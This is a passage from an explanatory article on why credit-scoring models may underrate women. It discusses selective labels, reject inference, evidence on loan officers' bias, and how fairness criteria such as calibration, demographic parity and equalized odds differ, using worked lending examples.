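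Only women's later repayment could show whether these higher scores were accurate. If both models were right about women on average, the women-only model must have lowered some women's scores by as much in total as it raised others. A one-point rise for 93% of women would then require an average fall of about 13 points for the other 7%. More probably, either the mixed model underrated women even though it included gender, or the women-only model overrated them.

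The researchers planned a trial that could help to settle this, described in J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model*. Both models would score each woman who applied for a digital loan. If only one model approved her, whether she was offered credit would be decided at random. The sample was 1,928 women, and Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the trial dates the project to 2018–2021. J-PAL still lists the results as forthcoming, so the early percentages remain the only published findings.

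The more complete evidence is from Mexico, where Chioda, Gertler and colleagues worked with RappiCard, a credit card company part-owned by a delivery app (*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, 2024). None of the applicants had a conventional credit score. The researchers predicted default, defined as payments more than 60 days overdue, from data such as the applicant's phone, email provider and delivery orders. They used data on 46,928 women and 76,114 men who had received cards, and tested the models on a fifth of them. They set the cutoff at a predicted repayment probability of 80%.

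Separate models approved 12.3% of the women the pooled model had rejected and rejected 4.0% of those it had approved. Out of every 1,000 women, 57 gained access to credit and 22 lost it. This raised women's approval rate from about 54% to 58%, while men's stayed at about 55%. The AUC was 0.750 for the separate models and 0.752 for the pooled one.

Chioda and colleagues conclude that separate models for women and men can make lending fairer without a meaningful loss of accuracy. However, their pooled model included gender, so the study tests whether separate training improves on a model that already has that information. It does not measure the effect of leaving gender out.

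The results on that question are less encouraging than the approval figures suggest. The AUC for women alone fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.740, and the default rate among all approved borrowers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%. For every 10,000 applicants, that is about 120 more loans and 34 more defaults, or a default rate of about 28% on the net additional lending. The cutoff was meant to exclude anyone whose risk of default was above 20%. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the separate models judged borderline applicants better. Chioda and colleagues do not report how often the newly approved women defaulted, which would be the most direct test.

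### When separate models do harm

Training on women alone removes the pooling error but leaves the model with fewer loans to learn from. Suppose women and men with the same features repay at a rate of about 92%, with women one point higher than men. Pooling equal numbers of women and men makes the score half a point too low for women. Separate averages avoid this error, but each uses half as many loans, so chance affects them more. They are more accurate on average only if the lender has more than about 1,500 women and 1,500 men with those features. If the gap is 8 points, a few dozen of each are enough.

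A detailed model divides borrowers into so many small groups that few lenders have 1,500 women in each. Good methods reduce the problem by using data from similar groups, but a model trained only on women cannot use data from men. In the car-loan data, the women's model was trained on only 220 defaults. This may be why 7 of the 25 categories that were significant in the full model were no longer significant for women. The women's model still had a slightly higher AUC for women than the blind model (0.806 against 0.794), but the test sample contained only 55 women who defaulted.

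Better estimates can also hurt some women. The women's model gives single women better scores than the blind model does, but it gives worse scores to women with three or more children, whose greater risk the blind model had mostly missed. These women lose the benefit of being pooled with fathers of large families. The Dominican trial was designed to look for this kind of harm, since it included women whom only the standard model would approve.

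## Why does repayment data not correct a mistaken score?

A lender that underestimates a group of applicants and refuses them never sees how they would have repaid, so nothing in its records shows that it was wrong. The records can also mislead the lender if they reflect earlier unequal treatment. These problems can keep women from getting loans, but they do not explain why women score too low at lenders that already lend to thousands of women.

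Aigner and Cain's argument that competition drives out mistaken employers assumes that employers can learn from experience. In their model, an employer hires from both groups and can later measure what each worker produces. They cite the economist Michael Spence, who concluded that in equilibrium employers' beliefs match what the market reveals. They add the condition that neither group is "completely isolated from employers."

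Lending often violates that condition. An employer who underpays a worker still sees her work, but a lender that refuses an applicant doesn't learn whether she would have repaid. A rival could profit by lending to her, but only if it knew the first lender was wrong, and it may have refused similar applicants too and so lack repayment data on them.

### No loan, no data

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues about bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned for trial.

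The missing outcomes can far outnumber the observed ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub granted 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. It refused the other 337,277 applications, or 86%, and its files contain no repayment outcomes for them.

A lender observes repayment only on the loans it makes (the selective labels problem), so its data can expose a score that is too high but not one so low that the applicant is refused. Suppose a lender breaks even if 85% of borrowers repay. A group of women would repay at 92%, but the lender believes the figure is 80%. It refuses them all, so a year later it has no repayment data from them that could change its mind. If the lender had instead overestimated a group's repayment rate as 90% when it was really 80%, it would have made the loans, and the defaults would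 have shown its mistake.

How many trial loans would correct the pessimistic lender depends on how firmly it holds its belief. We can express this firmness as a number of past loans, *m*. After *n* trial loans that repay at 92%, the lender's estimate is

(80% × *m* + 92% × *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

If repayments arrive at the average rate, the estimate passes 85% after about 8 trial loans when the belief is worth 10 past loans, and after about 72 when it is worth 100. With a belief worth 10 loans, four repayments in a row would be enough, but a single default would raise the number of trial loans needed to ten.

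Bad luck can also create the mistake. Suppose the lender starts out believing that 88% of these women repay, and gives this belief as much weight as the results of 10 loans. If the first woman it lends to defaults, its estimate drops to 80% and it stops lending to the group. This would happen to 8% of such lenders, even though the women are good customers.

### Why not run a test?

A lender with a weak belief has good reason to test it. If a lender's 80% estimate of the repayment rate carries only as much weight as evidence from 10 loans, the usual model of such beliefs still gives a 40% chance that the true rate is above 85%. A few trial loans cost little compared with the profits from years of lending, so a patient lender would make them.

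Suppose a lender believes that 80% of women repay, and gives that belief as much weight as a record of 100 loans. It then sees only about a 10% chance that the true rate is above 85%. If it borrows at 5% and charges about 23.5%, the interest rate needed to break even when 85% of borrowers repay, it expects to lose $62 on a trial loan of $1,000. Raising its estimate to 85% would take about 72 such loans if the true rate is 92%. A test therefore looks expensive to the lender, with an expected loss of nearly $4,500, although the 72 loans would actually earn it about $6,200.

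A test is also less attractive if rivals can use the results. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) model this problem in hiring. Each firm hires one worker and then leaves the market, so it gains nothing from what later firms learn. The firms share data on past hires and have no prejudice, and the groups are equally skilled. But firms must learn separately for each group how a CV or a reference relates to skill.

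Early on, firms may underestimate the smaller group by chance. Its members then rarely look like the best candidate, so firms hire few of them and learn little more about the group. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation. When the groups differ in size, the total loss from poor hiring grows roughly in proportion to the number of firms, so the average loss per firm never disappears. It shrinks towards zero when the groups are the same size, because the total then grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms.

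Komiyama and Noda's main remedy is to subsidise hiring workers about whom firms know little, until the data are rich enough. They also consider the Rooney Rule, under which each firm must interview at least one minority finalist. The interview gives the firm extra information about someone it would have overlooked. But the rule can also take an interview away from a more skilled majority candidate, so they favour using it only temporarily.

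Their model applies only partly to women who want consumer loans. Women made about 43% of the applications in the American platform's later data, so they were not a small minority. A lender can also approve everyone above its cutoff, whereas each firm in the model chooses a single winner. The model fits better where few applicants are women and funds are limited, as they might be in a loan programme for construction firms.

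Onuchic describes work by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn from workers' successes but grows if they learn from failures. Lending is probably closer to the second case, because a borrower who keeps paying produces no striking success and the lender has little reason to replace her with someone it has not tried.

### The subprime trap

*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) shows that a group can be shut out of cheap credit even when the lender knows that lending to it is profitable on average. In the paper's model, a mainstream bank charges a low interest rate and a subprime bank charges a high one. Borrowers belong to a majority or a minority group, and loans to the two groups earn the same average profit. Every borrower takes the cheapest loan offered.

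Both banks have to limit their risk of a large loss. Under a Value-at-Risk limit, a common tool in banking, the probability of losing more than a set amount must stay below a threshold, typically 1% or 5%. A bank can pursue profit only within this limit.

The mainstream bank's mistake concerns variance. It knows the average profit on minority loans but overestimates how much that profit fluctuates. Suppose it expects to earn $2 million a year from each group and may run at most a 5% risk of losing more than $10 million. On a bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. In millions of dollars, the bank can lend to both groups only if

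4 − 1.645 × (σ₁ + σ₂) ≥ −10

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of its profit from the majority and the minority. Their sum therefore cannot exceed about 8.5. If both are really 4, the bank could safely lend to everyone. But if it believes that the minority's figure is 6, the sum is 10, and it lends only to the majority.

The subprime bank can accept a larger sum because it charges a higher rate. If that rate raises its expected profit from $4 million to $7 million, it can accept a sum of up to 10.3, so it lends to the minority.

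Each bank sees repayments only on its own loans. The mainstream bank makes no minority loans in the first year, so it begins the second with the same belief and refuses the group again, as it does every year after that. Minority borrowers keep paying the subprime rate, although the mainstream bank would gain by lending to them.

A temporary subsidy can end the trap. In the example, a payment or guarantee of about $2.5 million would bring the bank within its limit. The bank would then lend to the minority and find that profits fluctuate less than it had estimated. Once its estimate fell from 6 to 5, it would need only $0.8 million, and at about 4.5 it would need no subsidy. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that the subsidy ends after a finite time if the group's true variance is low enough. The subprime bank then has to cut its rate to match the mainstream bank's.

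A subsidy also works in the simpler case of the lender that estimates an 80% repayment rate when the true rate is 92%. By its own estimate, the lender would need $62 to break even on the first $1,000 loan, and less on each later loan as repayments came in. If it gave its initial estimate as much weight as 100 observed loans, the subsidy would total about $1,800 over 72 loans.

The subprime trap depends on strong assumptions. Adding the two standard deviations is correct only if profits from the two groups rise and fall together. If they were independent, the combined figure in the example would be 7.2 instead of 10, and the bank would lend to both groups despite its mistake. The model also gives the bank's initial belief the weight of a single observation, so a few periods of lending correct it. If the bank gave that belief more weight, the subsidy would have to last longer.

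The model depends above all on the subprime bank keeping its repayment records to itself. If it reported them to a credit bureau, the mainstream bank could learn from how its rival's customers repaid. The trap is therefore most plausible where lenders do not share data, as with many informal and digital loans. Bouyamourn and Tolbert do not test the model on lending data, but offer it as an explanation for earlier American findings that Black and Hispanic borrowers were concentrated at high-risk lenders even when they had good credit records.

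### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to estimate statistically whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. It works best if the lender decided only on recorded features and approved at least some applicants of every kind, because refused applicants should then repay about as often as approved applicants with the same features. If the lender refused everyone with a certain kind of file, it has no approved applicants to compare them with. If staff overrode the score because of something outside the records, refused applicants may differ from approved ones with matching files.

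*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests these methods on unusually good data from the online lender Monedo. Monedo normally approved 20–40% of applicants, but it had also approved some loans at random. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on the ordinary loans and tested them on the random ones. The table gives each model's AUC and the default rate among the applicants it would approve.

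| How the model treats refused applicants | AUC | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Counts them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Assigns defaults by score range ("parceling") | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Adds guessed outcomes for selected ones | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter did the most harm, because it treats the lender's past doubts as observed defaults. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed themselves, uses one model to guess outcomes for some of the refused applicants and another to score new applicants. It lowered the default rate by 1.8 percentage points. They describe reject inference, the practice of estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, as a difficult problem with modest potential.

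Kozodoi and colleagues found more to gain from correcting how lenders test their models. In a simulation, a test on approved borrowers predicted that 1.4% of a model's future borrowers would default, but the true figure was about 21%. They propose averaging over many possible outcomes for the refused applicants, starting from an existing estimate of their risk. This worked much better than leaving refused applicants out, even when the starting estimate was poor. But they checked only estimates that were noisy or wrong for everyone. If a lender's estimate were wrong only for women, the test would include that error.

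More basically, a lender's records may not contain enough information to reveal the mistake. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined data from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted. Bücker and co-authors had used the same data in a 2013 study that tried to correct for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Such a correction needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but does not affect approval. The 2013 study used how many months applicants had lived at their current address, which turned out to predict almost nothing about default.

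Bücker found no better candidate for the correction among the bank's 13 characteristics. He then examined more than 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014, where the applicant's credit score affected approval about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. Lenders try to base approval on whatever predicts repayment, so a characteristic useful for the correction will usually have influenced approval as well.

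Some checks on refused applicants are circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scoring model for small Malaysian businesses, trained only on approved applicants. The model rated 256 of 264 refused applicants as high risk and none as low risk, and the paper concludes that the refusals reflected genuine risk. But nobody observed how these applicants would have repaid. The model's ratings match the earlier decisions, which we would expect whether or not those decisions were right.

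### Lending to some applicants at random

The surest way to learn how refused applicants would repay is to approve some of them at random. Onuchic describes work by Li, Raymond and Bergman, who compare hiring to a gambler's choice between slot machines. A firm can keep choosing people from groups with a proven record, or try people from less familiar groups to learn how good they are. Algorithms that sometimes try less familiar groups can choose better people over time and treat groups more equally.

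The number of loans a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the mistake. To show with 95% confidence that a group's repayment rate is above 85%, a lender needs about 58 loans if the true rate is 92%, but more than 4,600 if it is 86%. Random lending therefore works well for discovering that a group is much safer than the lender thought, but detecting an error of one percentage point this way is expensive.

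A lender can limit the cost of trial loans by making them to applicants who score just below the cutoff, where it expects small losses. The Dominican trial of women-only scoring similarly limits its random lending to women on whom the two models disagree. Rules that require equal approval rates can also produce repayment data on people the lender would otherwise have refused.

### Is it a mistake or dislike?

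Economists have paid little attention to mistaken beliefs as a cause of discrimination. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed papers on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62% discussed whether discrimination came from dislike of a group or from beliefs about it, but fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

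Researchers who don't consider that a lender may be underrating women by mistake can wrongly conclude that it dislikes them, because mistaken beliefs and dislike can lead a lender to refuse exactly the same applicants.

Bohren and colleagues suggest asking decision-makers what they believe, giving them more information about each applicant, or giving them accurate information about the group. The last method can also show why someone holds a mistaken belief, because a person who merely lacked information should change their decisions after receiving it, while a person who wants to hold the belief may not.

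*Bad Taste* (Montoya, Parrado and colleagues, 2020) used this method on real loan officers in Chile. The researchers recruited 404 women and men with similar incomes and credit histories to email standardized loan requests to 629 officers at nine banks. Women's requests were 18.3% less likely to be approved than men's. Officers whose survey answers showed a preference for male clients approved women 54% less often than men, while the other officers treated the sexes equally.

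Two months earlier, half the officers had read that women repay better than men and that discrimination is costly. Reading this did not reduce discrimination overall, and officers who preferred male clients discriminated more afterward. So lack of information does not seem to have been their main problem. But the message combined a fact with a warning, and some officers may have reacted to the warning.

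Montoya and colleagues also found some evidence that competition reduces discrimination. Among officers who preferred men, the approval gap was larger where a few banks dominated the local market. Even so, competition gives banks little reason to change, because the whole industry lost only $5.8 million a year in profit on the kinds of loans in the study. The experiment may also overstate the discrimination a typical woman faces, since official records of actual applications showed almost no difference in approval between similar women and men. The experiment's applicants were aged 25 to 35, mostly new to the bank, and not allowed to negotiate.

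Competition can also be weak because searching takes time, as Onuchic illustrates with a 1995 model of the job market by the economist Dan Black. In the model, some employers refuse to hire Black workers. Those workers therefore accept lower wages elsewhere, and even unprejudiced employers offer them less. A woman who expects other lenders to refuse her might likewise accept a higher interest rate from an unprejudiced lender.

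Discrimination can also affect the terms of a loan without affecting approval. Montoya and colleagues describe an experiment by Brock and De Haas in which employees of a Turkish bank reviewed past loan applications after the researchers had changed the applicants' gender at random. The employees approved women as often as men but asked women more often for a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. The difference came mostly from employees who were young, were inexperienced or had shown bias in a separate test.

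### Replacing the loan officer's judgement

*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) compares loan officers with an automatic rule more directly, using 1,883 small businesses that applied to a bank in Peru in 2012 and 2013. The owners took a test of personality, intelligence and honesty on a tablet. Those who scored above a threshold automatically received a loan offer for an amount that depended on their score. For the others, a loan officer visited the business, checked the owner's ordinary credit score and made the decision.

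People just above and just below such a threshold should be similar, so the researchers compared women and men close to it. The table shows women's results relative to men's, adjusted for age, sales, sector and other differences.

| | Below the threshold (loan officer) | Above the threshold (automatic) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | About the same | About the same |
| Took out a new loan from any lender | 18 points lower | No significant difference |
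| Size of new loans | About 45% smaller | No significant difference |
| Had overdue debt two years later | 6 points lower | 5 points lower |

The paper reports a 61% gap in loan size, but that figure is a log difference of 0.606 misread as a percentage. The gap is actually about 45%. The estimate comes from only 187 borrowers and is significant only at the 10% level. Above the threshold, women's loans were still about 19% smaller, though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that automatic approval closed the gap in borrowing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it equalized loan sizes.

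Arraiz and colleagues infer that loan officers offered women worse terms, which many of them declined. This is plausible, but the researchers could not see the terms of the declined offers. Before the pilot, similar women and men had borrowed equally often. The researchers suggest that the bank's officers discriminated because they had little experience with small businesses. The Turkish evidence also supports this explanation, so lending to women may gradually correct an officer's beliefs even where a written statistic does not.

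Higher risk among the women doesn't explain the gap. They had overdue debt less often, and automatic approval did not lead to more defaults. Below the threshold, women may have defaulted less because they borrowed less, but above it they borrowed about as often as men and still fell behind less. The comparison above the threshold is close to a calibration test because the women and men had similar test scores. It suggests that the automatic score still underrated women somewhat, even though it removed the officers' influence.

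### When the records themselves are biased

A model that learns from loan officers' decisions preserves their bias. Suppose officers approved 65% of men and 55% of women who posed the same risk. A model trained to predict approval will give lower scores to applicants whose files resemble the women's. Its predictions may match past approvals perfectly, so only a comparison with repayment would reveal the error. A model trained on past credit limits would have the same problem.

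*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a well-known example from American health care, an algorithm that was meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs but predicted their health costs instead. It favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed.

Lenders sometimes lack repayment data and have to predict something else. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) used African data on bank account ownership as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider. The paper acknowledges that account ownership depends partly on factors such as where bank branches are. If women have fewer accounts because they live farther from a branch, a model trained to predict ownership will rate them lower for a reason unrelated to repayment.

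The Peruvian test avoided this problem because its developers compared borrowers who defaulted with borrowers who repaid, and owners of more profitable businesses with owners of less profitable ones. They used past data, but not a bank's past approval decisions.

Repayment records can reflect unequal treatment. Suppose women and men both repay 94% of loans at 15% interest and 91% of loans at 25%. If a lender has charged men 15% and women 25%, women will look riskier in its records. A model that uses gender but ignores loan terms will score women at 91% and appear to justify the higher rate. The lender would discover that women are equally safe only by offering some of them the lower rate.

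Unequal terms can also make women look safer than they are. Smaller loans may be easier to repay, so a lender that gives women less money might record fewer defaults among them than it would at equal amounts. Women's better repayment in some markets may therefore partly reflect smaller loans, but this explanation does not apply to the American platform, where women's loans were slightly larger than men's.

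Biased records do not explain the error on that platform either. Coots and colleagues trained their model on repayment, not on past approvals, and women and men paid almost the same interest. If harsher terms had damaged women's repayment record, a model trained on that record would have predicted their defaults accurately while those terms lasted, but this model predicted more defaults among women than occurred.

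### What if women already have loans?

Selective labels can hide an error they did not cause. The lender in the earlier example used a gender-blind model and refused everyone with a short credit file, including women who were good risks. After that, it lends only to people with long files, and the men and women among them repay equally often. A calibration test on these borrowers therefore shows no gap between the sexes, and neither does a model retrained on them, even if it includes gender.

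But the trap cannot explain an error in borrowers' scores, because the lender observes whether borrowers repay. The American platform and TymeBank each had records of thousands of loans, many of them to women, far more than the 72 that would correct even a fairly firm belief in the earlier example. The lenders had evidence that women repaid better than their scores predicted, but a gender-blind model cannot use it.

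## Which fairness constraints correct the score, and which only change who is approved?

Calibration is the only common fairness constraint that corrects the score. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds apply to the lender's decisions, so a lender can satisfy any of them while its model still underestimates how often women repay. These rules can get some underrated women a loan, but they don't lower the interest rate that comes with a low score.

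### Five definitions

Let *X* be an applicant's recorded features and *S* her score. *D* is 1 if the lender approves her, and *Y* is 1 if she repays or would have repaid. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(*D* = 1 | woman) is the chance that the lender approves a woman.

- Gender-blindness: *S* depends only on *X*, so a woman and a man with the same features get the same score.
- Demographic parity: P(*D* = 1 | woman) = P(*D* = 1 | man).
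- Equal opportunity: P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, woman) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, man).
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, plus P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, woman) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, man).
- Calibration within each gender: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, woman) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, man) = *s*, for every score *s*.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for demographic parity. They objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity can also forbid perfect decisions. If 90 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men would repay, a lender that knew who would repay could not approve exactly those people, because the approval rates would differ.

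Some definitions of calibration are weaker than the one above. The definition in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) requires only that people with the same score have the same outcomes, whatever their group. A model that rated everyone five points too low would meet that standard.

### One example under each rule

The earlier short-file example shows how these rules differ. A lender knows only whether each of 100 women and 100 men has a short or a long credit file. Among people with short files, the 60 women repay at 92% and the 40 men at 84%. Everyone else repays at 95%. The lender's cutoff is 90%, its break-even repayment rate, so a default costs it nine times what a repaid loan earns. The table gives the lender's profit as a multiple of what one repaid loan earns.

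| Rule | Score of women with short files | Women approved | Men approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-blindness | 88.8% | 40 | 60 | 50.0 |
| Demographic parity | 88.8% | 60 | 60 | 54.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 88.8% | 62 | 60 | 54.5 |
| Calibration within gender and file length | 92% | 100 | 60 | 62.0 |

Leaving gender out of the model causes the scoring error, and the parity rules don't correct it. Demographic parity at the men's 60% approval rate gives loans to 20 of the 60 women with short files. The lender has to choose them at random because all 60 have the same score.

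Equal opportunity helps slightly more of them. The lender approves 57 of the 90.6 men who would repay, or 62.9%. To match that rate, it must approve 58.6 of the 93.2 women who would repay. Women with long files account for 38 of these, so the lender must make about 22 loans to women with short files to reach the other 20.6.

Calibration within gender and file length raises these women's score to 92%, so the lender approves all 60. The score of men with short files falls to 84%, but the lender was already refusing them.

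Equalized odds is much harder to satisfy here. File length predicts repayment better for men than for women, so the lender can match both error rates across the two groups only by judging men less accurately. If it approves the same women as under equal opportunity, it must refuse about 17 of the 60 men with long files and approve about 19 of the 40 with short files. Its profit falls to about 34. Approving all 200 applicants would also satisfy equalized odds and earn 38.

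The parity rules also leave interest rates wrong. A lender that borrows at 5% and prices each loan to break even would charge 18.2% at a score of 88.8%, but 14.1% at 92%. A woman approved under a parity rule would overpay by about $41 on a $1,000 loan.

Once the scores are accurate, the same rules can work against women. The lender then approves all 100 women and 60 men. To restore demographic parity, it would have to turn away 40 women who are good customers or lend to 40 more men on whom it expects to lose money.

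*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) gives a similar warning about car insurance. Women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history, so charging both the same price overcharges women.

### Calibration can hide a crude score

A lender could pass the calibration test by ignoring file length and giving every woman a score of 93.2% and every man 90.6%, the average repayment rate for each sex. But this score has an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.60 for the gender-blind score and 0.64 for a score that uses both gender and file length. With a cutoff of 90%, the lender would approve everyone, including the 40 men whose repayment rate is only 84%.

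A crude score can also keep women out and still pass the calibration test. If the cutoff were 94% and the lender ignored file length only for women, it would refuse every woman, including the 40 who repay at 95%, but still approve the 60 men with long files.

An auditor can catch this by comparing repayment between women and men with the same score and similar files, and by checking how well the score separates good and bad risks within each sex. The first check needs a lot of data, since each extra feature divides the borrowers into smaller groups.

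### Why no score meets every criterion

The conflict between these criteria became widely known through COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Defenders of COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants in the data and 39% for white defendants.

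Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision. In lending terms, let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *v* the share of its approved borrowers who repay, and *t* the share of its creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves. Then

share of defaulters approved = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If *v* and *t* are the same for women and men but *p* differs, the lender will necessarily approve different shares of the women and men who would default.

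In the earlier example of equalized odds, 90 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men would repay, and in each group the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default. As a result, 4% of its female borrowers default, compared with 8.6% of its male borrowers. To lower the men's default rate to 4% while still approving 64 creditworthy men, the lender could approve only 2.7 of the 20 men who would default, or 13%. This would violate equalized odds, because the lender approves 30% of the women who would default.

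Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender can predict every outcome perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who repay have the same average score in every group, and that people who default do too.

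A little algebra shows why. Call the average score *x* among people who repay and *y* among people who default, and suppose both averages are the same for women and men. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its repayment rate *p*, so

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*)

The right-hand side is the same for both sexes, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the first equation holds for any *p*.

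The accurate score in the short-file example fails in this way. Women who repay have an average score of 93.2%, compared with 90.9% for men who repay. The score is accurate for both sexes, but a man who will repay tends to score lower than a woman who will repay because more of the men who look like him in the available information default.

The conflict is milder when repayment rates are close. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal repayment rates or prediction is nearly perfect. On the American platform, women's and men's default rates differed by only 1.3 percentage points, so the theorem does not rule out such a score there. But the score may not be useful. If two groups repay at the same rate, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions but doesn't help the lender predict who will repay.

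Hardt and colleagues would give up calibration rather than equalized odds. They regard calibration as a sign that a score makes full use of group membership, not as protection against discrimination. This worry is reasonable for a group whose low average counts against its creditworthy members. It applies less to women who repay better than men with the same features, because leaving group membership out of the model makes their scores too low.

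### Can a constraint undo biased records?

Fairness constraints usually make a model fit its training data less well. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed that this can be an advantage if the data are wrong. Under some conditions, a model trained on biased records with an equal opportunity constraint learns the rule that would be most accurate on the true records.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men have good files, and another 100 of each have poor files. In both sexes, 80% of people with good files repay, and 20% of people with poor files do. The most accurate rule is to approve everyone with a good file. But the lender's records are missing a random four-fifths of the women who repaid. That leaves 16 repayments and 20 defaults among women with good files, and 4 repayments and 80 defaults among women with poor files.

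A model that only minimizes errors in these records will refuse every woman, because that produces 60 errors, fewer than the 64 produced by approving good files for both sexes.

Equal opportunity changes the result by making the model approve good files for both sexes, which is the right rule. If the model approves everyone with a good file, it approves 80 of the 100 men who repaid and 16 of the 20 recorded women who repaid. Both shares are 80% because the missing women were missing at random, so this rule meets the constraint. If the model refuses every woman, it must also refuse every man, which raises the errors to 120.

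That rule fails demographic parity because it approves 50% of the men but only 36 of the 120 women left in the records, or 30%. Equalized odds works in this case, but it fails if the records mislabel women instead of losing them. Suppose half the women who repaid are recorded as defaulters. The right rule then approves 40% of the women recorded as defaulters but only 20% of the men, so it violates equalized odds, though it still satisfies equal opportunity. Reweighting women's recorded repayments can correct either kind of error alone, but may fail when both occur.

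Blum and Stangl proved that enforcing equal opportunity recovers the best rule, however severe these biases are, if the affected group makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people. If the group is larger or the data noisier, severe bias can make refusing everyone look best. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided the most accurate rule is fair and sufficiently robust.

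Several of Blum and Stangl's assumptions don't fit women's credit scores. They assume that both groups truly repay at the same rate, but women repaid more often in most of the lending data. They also treat refusing someone who would repay and approving someone who would default as equally bad, though a default usually costs a lender far more.

The assumption that records are lost at random is an even bigger problem, because which outcomes a lender loses depends on people's files. Once the lender in the short-file example has records only of people with long files, it approves every recorded repayer of both sexes. Equal opportunity then seems to hold perfectly, although the lender refuses all the women with short files.

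Coots and colleagues removed the error on the American platform by adding gender and race to their model, so the records did not need correcting.

### Testing a model and finding the cause

Auditors see only a sample of loans, so they need to know whether a gap between women and men could be chance. Hurlin and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026, use a chi-squared test. It compares the number of people in each category with the number expected if gender made no difference:

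sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The gender-blind lender in the short-file example approves 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. Without a gender difference, we would expect 50 approvals and 50 refusals in each group. Each of the four counts differs from this by 10. Squaring that difference and dividing by the expected 50 gives 2 for each count, or 8 in total. Chance alone would produce a total that large less than 1% of the time. With 10 women and 10 men and the same approval rates, the total would be only 0.8, which chance could easily produce. The same method can test equal opportunity or equalized odds by comparing women and men with the same repayment outcome, and calibration by comparing those in the same score band.

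Hurlin and colleagues also look for the features responsible. They set one feature to the same value for every applicant, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and rerun the test. If the model now passes, that feature may have helped it distinguish women from men.

They tried this on 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women. About 35% of the women defaulted, compared with 28% of the men. Most models that used gender failed the fairness tests, and most that did not use it passed. But small changes in settings mattered. One decision tree passed, while another with slightly different size limits failed almost every test.

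Six features could each account for the second tree's failure. The most surprising was whether the applicant had a telephone, which was only weakly related to gender or default. Treating everyone as having no telephone made the tree pass every test and lowered its AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833. Retraining the model without a feature was often worse. It sometimes left the gap in place, and retraining without the applicant's bank account status cut the AUC to 0.673.

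This method can equalize decisions without making the scores correct. If the lender in the short-file example treated everyone as having a long file, every applicant would score 95% and get a loan. Approval rates would match, but the scores of applicants with short files would be too high, by 3 points for women and 11 points for men.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a score is accurate. An auditor needs roughly 15,000 loans to each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 10% and 11%. A sample with 310 women could not reveal an error the size of those at TymeBank or the American platform. The German models were tested on the same loans they were trained on.

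Hurlin and colleagues repeated the exercise on Taiwanese credit card data, keeping 8,575 customers for testing. Most models passed again, and the researchers argue that the data set is too large for low statistical power to explain the result, which is true for large gaps. But with about 22% of these customers defaulting, a test on 8,575 people can reliably detect only an overall gap of about two and a half percentage points or more.

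### Separate cutoffs

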